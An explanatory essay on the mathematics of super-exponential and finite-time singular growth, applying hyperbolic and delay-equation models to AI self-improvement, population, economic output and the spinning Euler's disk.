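# Super-exponential growth toward a technological singularity: how it is modelled and what would happen near it

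## What it means for growth to approach a singularity

A growing quantity approaches a singularity when its growth speeds up so sharply that, if the pattern continued, the quantity would pass every finite level before a definite date. This is called singular growth, and the date is called the singular time, t*. Since 1960, researchers have fitted curves with a singular time to world population, economic output and stock prices. Models of artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same mathematics, because singular growth usually comes from a process that speeds itself up, and AI systems have begun to help with the research that produces better AI systems.

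The main kinds of growth differ in their doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the most common form of singular growth, the quantity varies inversely with the time left until t*, or with some power of that time. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and take two years to reach 2.

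| Rise | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 to 4 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 4 to 8 | 8 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| 8 to 16 | 16 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| 1 to 1,024 | 2,046 years | 20 years | 4 years, less about 34 hours |

The hyperbolic column follows the formula 4/(4 − t), with t in years. Each doubling takes half of the time left before t = 4, so an unlimited number of doublings fits inside four years. An exponential has a finite value on every date, however high its percentage growth rate.

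A quantity's doubling time can shrink toward zero without producing a singularity. Suppose the nth doubling takes 2/n years, so that successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. The quantity still outgrows every exponential, but the doubling times add up to an unlimited number of years, so it never becomes infinite. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising until it overtakes every exponential, and singular growth is the more extreme case. The two are hard to tell apart early on. For example, this series and the hyperbolic one in the table are identical for the first three years.

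### AI researchers who speed up their own computers

The numbers in the hyperbolic column come from an argument about computers that goes back to the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells it in its simplest form. Computing speed doubles every two years while human engineers do the work. AI researchers then take over, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4. Every doubling takes two years by the researchers' own clocks, so they never run out of time, but on the calendar the whole series ends after four years.

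The original version, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out, has money in it. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together and starting at 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = m c

In the first equation, a budget of R a year adds machine researchers at the current price. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff chose m so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years.

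With any positive budget, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff put the date about 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it was about 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth about 21.5. A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the later growth comes from the feedback.

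All of this rests on generous assumptions. Ord points out that progress in chips has needed more and more labour and capital, that it has physical limits, and that a factory can bring out a new generation of chips only so fast. The last point concerns the generation time, which is how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. In the simple argument, this time shrinks to zero.

### What people mean by "singularity"

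An infinity in an equation is only one meaning of "singularity". Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings found in the literature, which fall mainly into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The list also includes infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. He thinks the name has done harm because it lets critics assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one and dismiss the subject as unphysical.

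The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations of the passage leave out that proviso. Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. If each machine improved on its predecessor by less than the one before, or took just as long to build, there would be no singular time.

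The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, people will reach "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how ever faster technical change seemed to be leading to a singularity beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Prediction can fail in Vinge's sense without any quantity becoming infinite, if change is so large that past experience is no longer a guide.

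Economists use the term in a weaker sense. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus meant a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy and growth accelerates sharply. An economy could cross that boundary and then grow exponentially at a faster rate. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), Kendiukhov notes that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that never does. He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time.

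The strong kind of singularity would lead to the other kinds only if the quantity that became infinite were general intelligence. Ord gives the example of a system's average working time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes at one kind of task. This would be a true mathematical singularity but might change very little.

### Ideas get harder to find, but researchers may get easier to make

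Whether research feeds on itself strongly enough to run away depends on how effort turns into progress. Economists describe this with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. Charles Jones introduced the version that most recent work starts from in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at λ = 0.5. The exponent β, which is above zero, reflects how ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

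Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. Because of the A^β term, a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower percentage progress as A rises. To keep the rate steady, the research workforce has to keep growing, and if λ and β are equal, it must double every time technology doubles. According to Ord's summary, Jones suggested that technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that this population growth had in turn kept technology growing exponentially.

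People take about two decades to raise and train, and better technology does not shorten that much. AI matters to the equation because it could make researchers something that a company builds. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the research labour that one unit of computing hardware delivers, and let C be the amount of hardware. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

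dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With hardware fixed, the course of growth depends on the power of A, the growth exponent p, which is now 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next one. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Some invented values show how strongly the outcome depends on λ and β. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. With λ = 1 and β = 0, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and growth becomes infinite after four years. This is the simple form of the argument from Solomonoff, which assumes that researchers never duplicate work and that ideas never get harder to find. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last, and the singular time is between ten and eleven years away. With these two values swapped,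 each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential and has no singular time, even though AI does all the research.

Ord points out that A measures efficiency after this substitution. The model therefore describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour, with no machine cleverer than a human researcher. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, but Good's intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model.

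Growth could look like an ordinary exponential until late in the record, when machines take over research from humans. In Kendiukhov's basic model, an AI's intelligence A grows at the rate kIA while human engineers of constant intelligence I do the work, so its growth is exponential. When A reaches I, the AI takes over the engineering, the rate becomes kA², and growth turns hyperbolic. If AI doubles every 18 months and humans start out 100 times ahead, the exponential phase lasts about ten years and the hyperbolic phase just over two. Misjudging the human lead by a factor of ten moves the date of the singularity by less than five years. Kendiukhov offers these figures only as an illustration, and they are no more than that, because they are based on processor speed as a stand-in for intelligence and the equation again leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He also expects AI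 to speed up the work well before it matches human engineers, which would bend the trend upward before the switch.

### Studying a date that nobody expects to reach

Researchers in this field generally expect their equations to fail before the singular time. Ord is not sure that anyone working on them believes A will actually become infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity in his model as a sign that the equations stop being valid as the date nears, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Even Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with a coming technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

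Some growth theorists go further and reject any equation that reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg describes work that requires knowledge to be finite at every future date and above zero at every past one, which only exact exponential growth (p = 1) satisfies. He replies that an abstract model of a complicated process need not hold for all time and should be judged by its fit to the past and present. That seems right, but a good fit to past data does not show that a model will hold in the future. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in November 2026, but population had left that curve by the 1970s, about half a century before that date.

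A model can fail shortly before its singular time t* and still describe most of the growth correctly. How much growth it captures depends on how close to t* it keeps fitting. If the hyperbola in the table stopped fitting a month before t*, the quantity would already have grown 48-fold, and if it stopped fitting a day before, about 1,460-fold.

That is the reason for treating the approach to a singularity as a shock scenario, one worked through to see its consequences and how a system would respond, whatever its probability. Bank supervisors similarly test banks against a deep recession that they do not forecast. Here the exercise is to follow growth rates upward and ask which inputs run short and which institutions can still adjust in time. Kendiukhov argues that the potential impact would justify the effort even if the event were extremely unlikely. Much of the impact also does not depend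 on the shape of the curve. Ord observes that a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research would deliver a decade of progress every year, even without a singularity.

In 1985, Solomonoff expected a growth factor of at least 100 before his equations broke down, and asked how a scientific community 100 times as large would affect everyone else. To illustrate, he imagined people encountering relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all in a single year. He added that society had had decades to adjust to nuclear energy and still had not adjusted very well.

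## The mathematics of growth that becomes infinite in finite time

Most models of singular growth come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the growing quantity, k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g = kA^(p−1). This rate is constant when p = 1, which makes growth exponential, and rises with A when p is above 1. Some animal populations grow in this second way when they are small, because individuals survive or breed better in company. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, and *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2012) connects it with the equation.

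### From the equation to a date

The first step is to collect A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. Adding up both sides from the start, when A has the value A0, gives

A0^(1−p) − A^(1−p) = (p − 1)kt

When p is above 1, the term A^(1−p) shrinks toward zero as A grows. The left side can therefore never exceed A0^(1−p), however large A becomes, but the right side rises steadily with time. A becomes infinite when the right side reaches that limit, at

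t* = A0^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k)

The growth rate at the start is kA0^(p−1), so t* is also 1/((p − 1)g). Any date can count as the start, which makes this a general rule:

time left = 1/((p − 1)g)

The full path of A is A0 × (t*/(t* − t))^(1/(p−1)), a hyperbola when p = 2 and a power of one otherwise.

The equation alone does not fix the singular time, which also depends on the starting value of A. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) therefore calls such a singularity "spontaneous" or "movable". The formula for the singular time also gives a bound when the exact law of growth is unknown. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if A always grows at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the formula's date.

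With p = 2, the time left before A becomes infinite is 1/g, where g is the current growth rate. If A is growing by 3% a year, it has 1/0.03, or about 33 years, left. Its growth rate doubles to 6% after 17 years, when A has also doubled. Growth reaches 30% a year with 3.3 years left, when A is 10 times its starting level, and 100% a year with one year left. At that point A is still only 33 times its starting level, which steady 3% growth would reach in about 117 years.

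Most of the increase comes at the end. The first 33-fold rise takes 32 years. The second takes just under a year and ends eleven days before A becomes infinite. Someone judging by the level of A would see little unusual until the final few years. The growth rate is an earlier warning sign, since it has risen tenfold by the time 3.3 years remain.

### How small errors move the date

The time left before growth becomes infinite depends on p − 1, the amount by which the growth exponent exceeds 1. If p is close to 1, even a small error in it causes a large percentage error in p − 1. Every case in the table starts at 3% growth.

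| Growth exponent p | Years to the singular time | Years until growth reaches 30% | Rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 15 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 67 | 60 | 100-fold |
| 1.1 | 333 | 300 | 10 billion-fold |
| 1.01 | 3,333 | 3,000 | 10^100-fold |

At p = 2, changing p by 0.05 moves the date of the singularity by less than two years. At p = 1.1, the same change puts the singularity between 222 and 667 years away, and an error of 0.1 can remove it altogether. For a given p, the time remaining is inversely proportional to the growth rate. At p = 2, the singularity is 50 years away if growth is 2% a year and 25 years away if growth is 4%.

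The roboticist Hans Moravec used a computer algebra program to examine what happens as p approaches 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he writes the exponent as 1 + 1/n and sets k and the starting value of A to 1, which gives the solution (n/(n − t))^n. The singularity is at t = n, so it moves later as n increases but still occurs for every finite n. In the limit, the solution becomes the ordinary exponential e^t, which has no singularity.

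The last column shows that with p = 1.1, A has to rise ten billion-fold before growth speeds up from 3% to 30%, and few real quantities can grow that much. So when the growth exponent is just above 1, the equation has a singularity, but growth is exponential for most practical purposes.

### Between exponential and singular growth

Real growth need not follow a power of A. Ord treats the general case dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero. The time that A takes to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from A0 to infinity gives

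t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to ∞

A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the integral converges, and the integral's value is the time at which this happens. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. Mathematicians call the test Osgood's, and Jafari and colleagues use that name. The integral converges for any f that eventually grows faster than A^p for some p > 1.

If f(A) = kA log A, growth is super-exponential because f(A) increases faster than A, but the integral of 1/f(A) diverges, so A does not become infinite in finite time. The logarithm of A obeys d(log A)/dt = k log A and so grows exponentially, which makes the growth of A double-exponential. Its percentage growth rate doubles at fixed intervals. If growth starts at 3% a year and the rate doubles every 17 years, it reaches 6% at the same time as in the p = 2 case above. In year 33, when A becomes infinite in the p =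 2 case, the double exponential is growing at 12% a year.

According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the form A log A because it avoids an infinity. Ord says this form could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity is proportional to log A. Their total output is then proportional to A log A. He adds that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow zone.

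Kurzweil also thought that long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. *singularity as phase transition* (2011), an abstract about six historical series on storing, moving and processing information, only partly supports him. Statistical tests rejected a plain exponential in all six series, but a hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not.

A small change to the growth rate can turn double-exponential growth into singular growth. Moravec found that, starting from A = 1, a growth rate of A(1 + log A) gives the double exponential exp(e^t − 1). Squaring the bracket gives exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives growth that is faster than double-exponential but still has no singularity, and the same is true however many further nested logarithms are included. Raising the last factor in any of these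 products to a power above 1 produces a singularity. Kendiukhov regrets that no single function marks the boundary.

Growth can also become infinite in finite time without being hyperbolic. According to Ord, f(A) = A(log A)² gives a path that outgrows every hyperbola, although its growth is less concentrated in the final moments. With f(A) = e^A, the path lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant but still becomes infinite. Small changes to f, such as an added constant or a slight fluctuation, usually don't remove the singularity as long as f stays above zero.

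### Why a finite record cannot settle which case holds

The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A up to infinity. Data cover only the levels that A has already passed, and that part of the integral is always finite. A growth rate that has followed A² exactly until today could keep following it, so that A becomes infinite at a finite time, or it could settle into a constant multiple of A, so that A never does.

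A curve that becomes infinite in finite time can stay close to one that never does for a long time. Suppose A starts at about 22,000, where its natural logarithm is 10, and follows dA/dt = kA log A, growing initially at 3% a year. At that level, a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by 1.1%. An analyst who measured this elasticity and assumed a power law would set the exponent p at 1.1 and expect a singularity in 333 years. After 50 years, the forecast is within 1% of the true value. After a century, A has risen 33-fold, against a forecast of 35-fold. In year 333, when the forecast becomes infinite, A is still finite and growing at about 8% a year.

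Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement and propose estimating the elasticity from records that AI companies already keep, such as power use and benchmark scores. In summary, they say runaway growth is possible if and only if improvement rises more than in proportion to capability. But their theorem guarantees a singularity only if the elasticity stays above 1 by some fixed margin at every level of capability beyond a certain point, and no record extends that far. A growth rate of A log A, for example, has an elasticity of 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 whenever A exceeds 1, but the margin shrinks toward zero as A grows and there is no singularity.

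Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 is only limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 only limited evidence against it. He suggests also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall.

Ord is right about the infinity itself, but the date when growth becomes very fast depends much less on unobserved levels of A. With p = 2, A takes 32 of the 33 years to grow from A0 to 33 times A0. If the power law holds over that range, growth will reach 100% a year after those 32 years, even if the law fails at higher levels. With p = 1.1, the same increase takes only 99 of the 333 years, so a forecast of the date relies much more on extrapolation.

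Noise makes the date of the explosion harder to predict. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth with random shocks that increased in proportion to A². Some runs exploded after about 26 periods, close to the 25 he gives for the version without noise. Others took 85 or 180, and some had not exploded when the simulation stopped after 200. Strong noise also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. Kendiukhov says that noise cannot make exponential growth look hyperbolic, which seems too strong, because a chance run of positive shocks can raise the growth rate for a while.

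Johansen and Sornette expect noise to matter less and less as the singular time approaches, because they assume shocks of limited size, which soon become small compared with the growth. The disagreement is therefore about whether shocks grow with the process. Johansen and Sornette still found many solutions that fitted almost equally well when they tried to fit the power law directly to historical series.

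### Quantities that explode only together

Two quantities can become infinite at the same date even if neither would do so alone. Kendiukhov's simplest example links economic output, Y, with the level of AI, A:

dY/dt = k₁YA

dA/dt = k₂YA

If AI stayed at a fixed level, output would grow exponentially, and if output stayed fixed, so would AI. When both can change, each raises the other's growth rate. If both start growing at 3% a year, they rise in step, so the product YA is proportional to the square of either one, and each follows the p = 2 hyperbola and becomes infinite after 33 years. If output starts at 1% and AI at 3%, the gap between their growth rates stays at two percentage points, and both become infinite after about 55 years. They must become infinite at the same time, because as long as one is finite, the other has a finite growth rate and cannot become infinite.

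Solomonoff's model contains another such pair, the size of the computer science community and the computing power available per dollar. The community grows linearly if the price of computing is fixed, and computing power per dollar grows exponentially if the size of the community is fixed. When the two are coupled, both become infinite at a finite time.

In Johansen and Sornette's version, the quantities would grow even more slowly on their own. They start from a standard growth model with technology A, capital K and a fixed labour force:

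dA/dt = bA^θ K^β

dK/dt = aA^(1−α) K^α

In the first equation, θ measures how strongly research depends on existing technology, and β measures how strongly it depends on capital. In the second, people save a fixed share of output and turn it into capital, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on capital. To test whether technology and capital can both become infinite in finite time, Johansen and Sornette assume that each varies as an inverse power of the time left before that point and check whether the powers on the two sides of each equation can match. They can if θ + β is above 1. For technology alone, θ would have to be above 1.

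The importance of the link between technology and capital can be seen with some invented values. Let θ = 0.5, β = 1 and α = 1/3. With capital fixed, technology grows as the square of time, and with technology fixed, capital grows as time to the power 1.5, both slower than any exponential. When the two interact, they become infinite at the same time. Near that time, each halving of the time left multiplies technology by 32 and capital by about 11, and technology grows as if it followed a single power law with p = 1.2. If β were 0.4 instead, θ + β would be 0.9 and there would be no singular time.

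Adding population growth to a model makes a singularity easier to reach. Johansen and Sornette model a population whose percentage growth rate depends on technology, and which does more research as it grows. The equations then have a singular time even if ideas build only weakly on earlier ideas. They offer this kind of link as the reason their fits to population and economic series gave similar dates, around 2052. Linked equations would produce a shared date, but the agreement does not show that the model has the right links.

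An elasticity below 1 for AI software, measured with everything else held constant, does not rule out a singularity in a larger system where software also raises investment or the supply of chips. However, the singularity would then depend on that feedback, and the slower parts of the larger system take time to respond.

### Decline that reaches zero

Shrinking quantities have their own version of singular growth. Take the equation dy/dt = −ky^q. If q = 1, y falls by a constant percentage and never quite reaches zero. If q is below 1, the percentage rate of decline rises as y gets smaller, and y reaches zero at a definite date. The same steps as before give

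time left = 1/((1 − q)d)

where d is the current percentage rate of decline. A quantity that is falling by 3% a year has 67 years left if q = 1/2. It has 33 years left if q = 0, which means that it loses the same absolute amount every year. The water level in a leaking tank follows q = 1/2, since water flows out at a speed proportional to the square root of its depth. The tank therefore empties completely, whereas an exponential decline would always leave some water.

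Growth to infinity and decline to zero in finite time are mathematically the same problem. If A = 1/y, the equation for decline becomes dA/dt = kA^(2−q), whose exponent is above 1 whenever q is below 1. When computing power per dollar becomes infinite in Solomonoff's model, the price of computing falls to zero. Close to the singular time, that price is proportional to the square of the time left, as the water level is.

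Johansen and Sornette give the example of Euler's disk, a spinning coin that settles onto a table. In the idealised equations, the coin turns faster and faster and completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time before coming to rest. Air drag and friction against the table limit the speed of a real coin, and its motion ends abruptly.

Yukalov and colleagues study a population that wears out its own environment. Their equation, in simplified units, is

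dx/dt = x − x²/(1 + b x(t − τ))

The denominator is the carrying capacity, the population the environment can support, and it depends on the population's size a time τ earlier. If b is negative, the population destroys resources, but the damage lowers the carrying capacity only after the delay. With a short delay, the population settles at a steady level or oscillates. With b below −1 and a long enough delay, it keeps living on resources it has already ruined until the carrying capacity reaches zero and the whole population dies out at a definite date. Yukalov and colleagues call this "finite-time death".

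The same equation can also make a population grow to infinity. If the starting population is above 1/|b|, the carrying capacity is negative from the start, and the crowding term adds to growth. Yukalov and colleagues interpret the resulting singularity as a boom followed by a crash. But a negative carrying capacity has no obvious ecological meaning, so the infinity may only show that the equation no longer applies.

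### Measures that keep a singularity and measures that remove it

There is no agreed scale for the intelligence of an AI system, so it matters whether a singularity on one scale would also appear on another. According to Ord, if neither measure can grow without limit unless the other does too, then either both have a singularity on the same date or neither has one.

Measuring a quantity on a different scale, such as by its square root, can change its growth exponent but not its singular time. If A follows dA/dt = kA² and is currently growing at a rate g, it becomes infinite after a time 1/g. The square root of A has a growth exponent of 3 instead of 2 and grows at half the percentage rate, so the time remaining is 1/((3 − 1) × g/2), which is also 1/g.

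Taking the logarithm of a quantity also preserves its singularity, although it can make the singularity hard to see. An earlier model, in Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), assumes that each equal addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so that knowledge is the logarithm of speed. When humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed rises exponentially. When computers add it in proportion to their speed, speed follows 1/(1 − t) and knowledge follows −log(1 − t). Both become infinite at t = 1, but by the time speed has risen a million-fold, knowledge has risen from zero to less than 14.

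Super-exponential growth is less robust than singular growth to such changes. A double exponential is super-exponential, but its logarithm grows only exponentially. Two researchers with the same observations could therefore disagree about whether progress was super-exponential if only one of them plotted the logarithm.

Switching to a measure that has a maximum can remove the singularity. Ord's example of the mean time between failures has no singularity if reliability is measured as the percentage of right answers instead. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its reliability rises linearly from 90% to 100% over ten years. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five years, 100 after nine years and 1,200 a month before the ten years are up, and then becomes infinite at ten years. This is an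 exact hyperbola with p = 2, even though nothing in the example feeds back on itself. A hyperbolic curve is therefore not enough to show that a process is speeding itself up.

Physicists distinguish between a coordinate singularity, which comes from the coordinates used to describe a system, and an essential singularity, which remains in any coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. The singularity at the centre is essential. Ord regards an infinite mean time between failures as a coordinate singularity, and he thinks that time horizons, a common measure of AI progress, behave somewhat similarly.

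Jafari and colleagues define a scale for AI capability that rises as errors on a set of benchmarks fall toward a minimum that no system can beat. If those minimum errors are correct, the scale has a maximum, so capability measured on it could never become infinite. Their blow-up theorems therefore need a measure with no upper limit.

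## What would interrupt the growth near the singular time

Real quantities stop following a singular curve before it reaches infinity, and a modeller can add a term to the equation to represent this. The term may stand for drag, the pace of human lives, the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes, or a maximum that the quantity cannot pass. Each produces a different curve and a different outcome on the date when the simple equation would have reached infinity.

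### Friction, finite size and a spinning coin

Johansen and Sornette expect friction and finite size to round off every real singularity. A finite system has a limited number of parts and limited room, so it cannot continue a pattern that needs ever more of both.

Friction removes a singularity only if it grows faster than the process it opposes. In hyperbolic growth with a friction term, dA/dt = kA² − cA, the squared term dominates once A is well above c/k, and A still becomes infinite. If the friction is cA³ instead, it equals the growth term at A = k/c, and A levels off there.

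Recent measurements suggest that friction causes Euler's disk, the spinning coin from the previous section, to speed up, whereas Johansen and Sornette think friction limits its speed. In *Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk*, Thorne, Zareei and colleagues (2026) filmed metal disks on glass, steel and aluminium with two cameras at 1,000 frames a second. As a disk loses energy to friction, it sinks closer to the table and its point of contact circles faster. Without friction, the disk would keep rolling at one tilt and one speed.

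Rolling friction accounts for most of the energy loss over the whole run. While it dominates, the disk's tilt shrinks roughly in proportion to the time left raised to the power 2/3. In the final seconds, drag in the thin layer of air under the disk becomes the main source of loss. Over the last tenth of a second, Thorne and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.46, close to the 4/9 that theory predicts for this kind of drag. All motion stopped 2 to 5 milliseconds after the singular time of the fitted curve, and they think the disk loses contact with the surface in that interval.

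The mathematician Keith Moffatt, who drew attention to the problem in 2000, also found that the infinity disappears within milliseconds, at the end of a run of about 100 seconds. According to Physics World's *The physics of a spinning coin*, he calculated that his equations fail at about 100 turns a second, when the disk would have to accelerate downward faster than gravity allows. The equations assume that the disk stays on the table, so the approach to infinity ends when that assumption stops being true.

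Most models of Euler's disk have a singularity because the disk's energy is finite. *Andy on Moffatt Disk*, a comment on Moffatt's theory, argues that a disk losing energy in any way must run out of it in finite time. *Imperfections, impacts, and the singularity of Euler's disk* (2017), however, mentions friction models in which the energy approaches zero but never reaches it. This happens if the losses shrink fast enough as the energy falls, as in exponential decay.

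The disk is also an example of a mild singularity. In the air-drag phase, its speed is proportional to the time left raised to the power −2/9. From 0.1 to 0.001 seconds before the end, the speed less than triples, whereas a p = 2 hyperbola would rise a hundredfold.

Earlier experimenters spun disks in a partial vacuum and concluded that air drag was negligible, but they looked mainly at the total spinning time, which air hardly affects. Thorne and colleagues lowered the air pressure to a tenth of normal and found a difference near the end of the motion. We could misread growth data in the same way, because a force too weak to notice in most of the data may control the last part of the growth.

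Johansen and Sornette apply the idea of rounding to world population. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, about 80 years before their singular date, or 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They take the slowdown since then as a sign that humanity has entered the transition to a new regime. But population left its curve much earlier than the coin, which follows its own until a few thousandths of 1% of its run remains. Growth had reached only about 2% a year by then, so the record contains none of the very fast growth that would make a singularity matter. Counting a slowdown as evidence of an approaching singularity also makes the claim hard to disprove.

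### A fixed human timescale

The physicist Sergei Kapitza blamed the failure of the population hyperbola on the length of human life. On a p = 2 hyperbola, the number of people added each year varies as the inverse square of the time left. In the last year or so, the population would have to double in less than a year, which is impossible for people. Kapitza added a constant, τ, to represent the human lifespan and reproductive years:

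dN/dT = C/((T₁ − T)² + τ²)

N is the population and T is the calendar year. In the best fit in the 1990s, C was 186 billion, T₁ was 2007 and τ was 42 years.

Centuries before T₁, τ² is too small to matter and the curve is a hyperbola. Within a few decades of T₁, τ² limits the yearly increase, which peaks at C/τ², about 105 million people, in 2007 and then falls as a mirror image of its rise. The population follows an S-shaped curve toward πC/τ, about 14 billion, and reaches half of that in 2007.

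The equation appears to tie growth to the calendar, but a little algebra removes the date:

dN/dT = (C/τ²) sin²(τN/C)

When the population is small, the right side is close to N²/C, which gives the hyperbola. The right side falls to zero when N reaches πC/τ, so the fixed timescale limits the population even though Kapitza assumed no shortage of food, land or energy.

The ceiling is sensitive to τ. The model levels off at about 25 billion people if τ is 25 years and about 10 billion if it is 55. Kapitza also estimated τ mainly from recent data, after the slowdown had begun, so the fit is weak evidence that the model could have predicted the slowdown. Even with that data, percentage growth in the model peaks in 1989, about two decades late.

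### Feedback that takes time

AIs doing research might not be limited by the timescale of human lives, but their feedback loop would still take time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cover that distance, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, each step could take months or years. The equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out this delay, so in the model every improvement speeds up research immediately.

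Suppose each loop takes a month and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five months. Under the smooth equation dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one month. The stepped version stays finite because any period contains a limited number of loops and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds however fast the gains increase. It also holds if the loops get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

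A laboratory can start new projects before the old ones end, so improvements may arrive more often than once per loop. A delay equation allows for this:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

The growth rate now depends on the value A had a time T earlier. If f(A) = A², T is one month and A was 1 until the start, A reaches 2 after one month, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and 78 after four. Growth is super-exponential, but A cannot become infinite, because the growth rate in each month depends only on A's values in the month before. According to Ord, a singularity requires T to shrink toward zero quickly enough. The delay also prevents a singularity only if it applies to all of the feedback. In the earlier population model with a delayed carrying capacity, another part of the equation responded at once, so the population could still become infinite.

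Ord's main result covers loops of changing length. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the amount that it adds to A. Then A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the loops shorten too slowly, so that their times sum to infinity, only finitely many loops fit before any given date, and A is still finite on that date however large the gain from each loop. If the loop times have a finite sum and the gains sum to infinity, A passes every level by the date when the total loop time has elapsed, because infinitely many loops fit before then.

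Loops that take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on get shorter too slowly for infinitely many to finish in a finite time. If they take 1 year, 1/4 year, 1/9 year and so on, they all finish within about 1.64 years. Moravec had found the same for generations of machines. Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time if the nth is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

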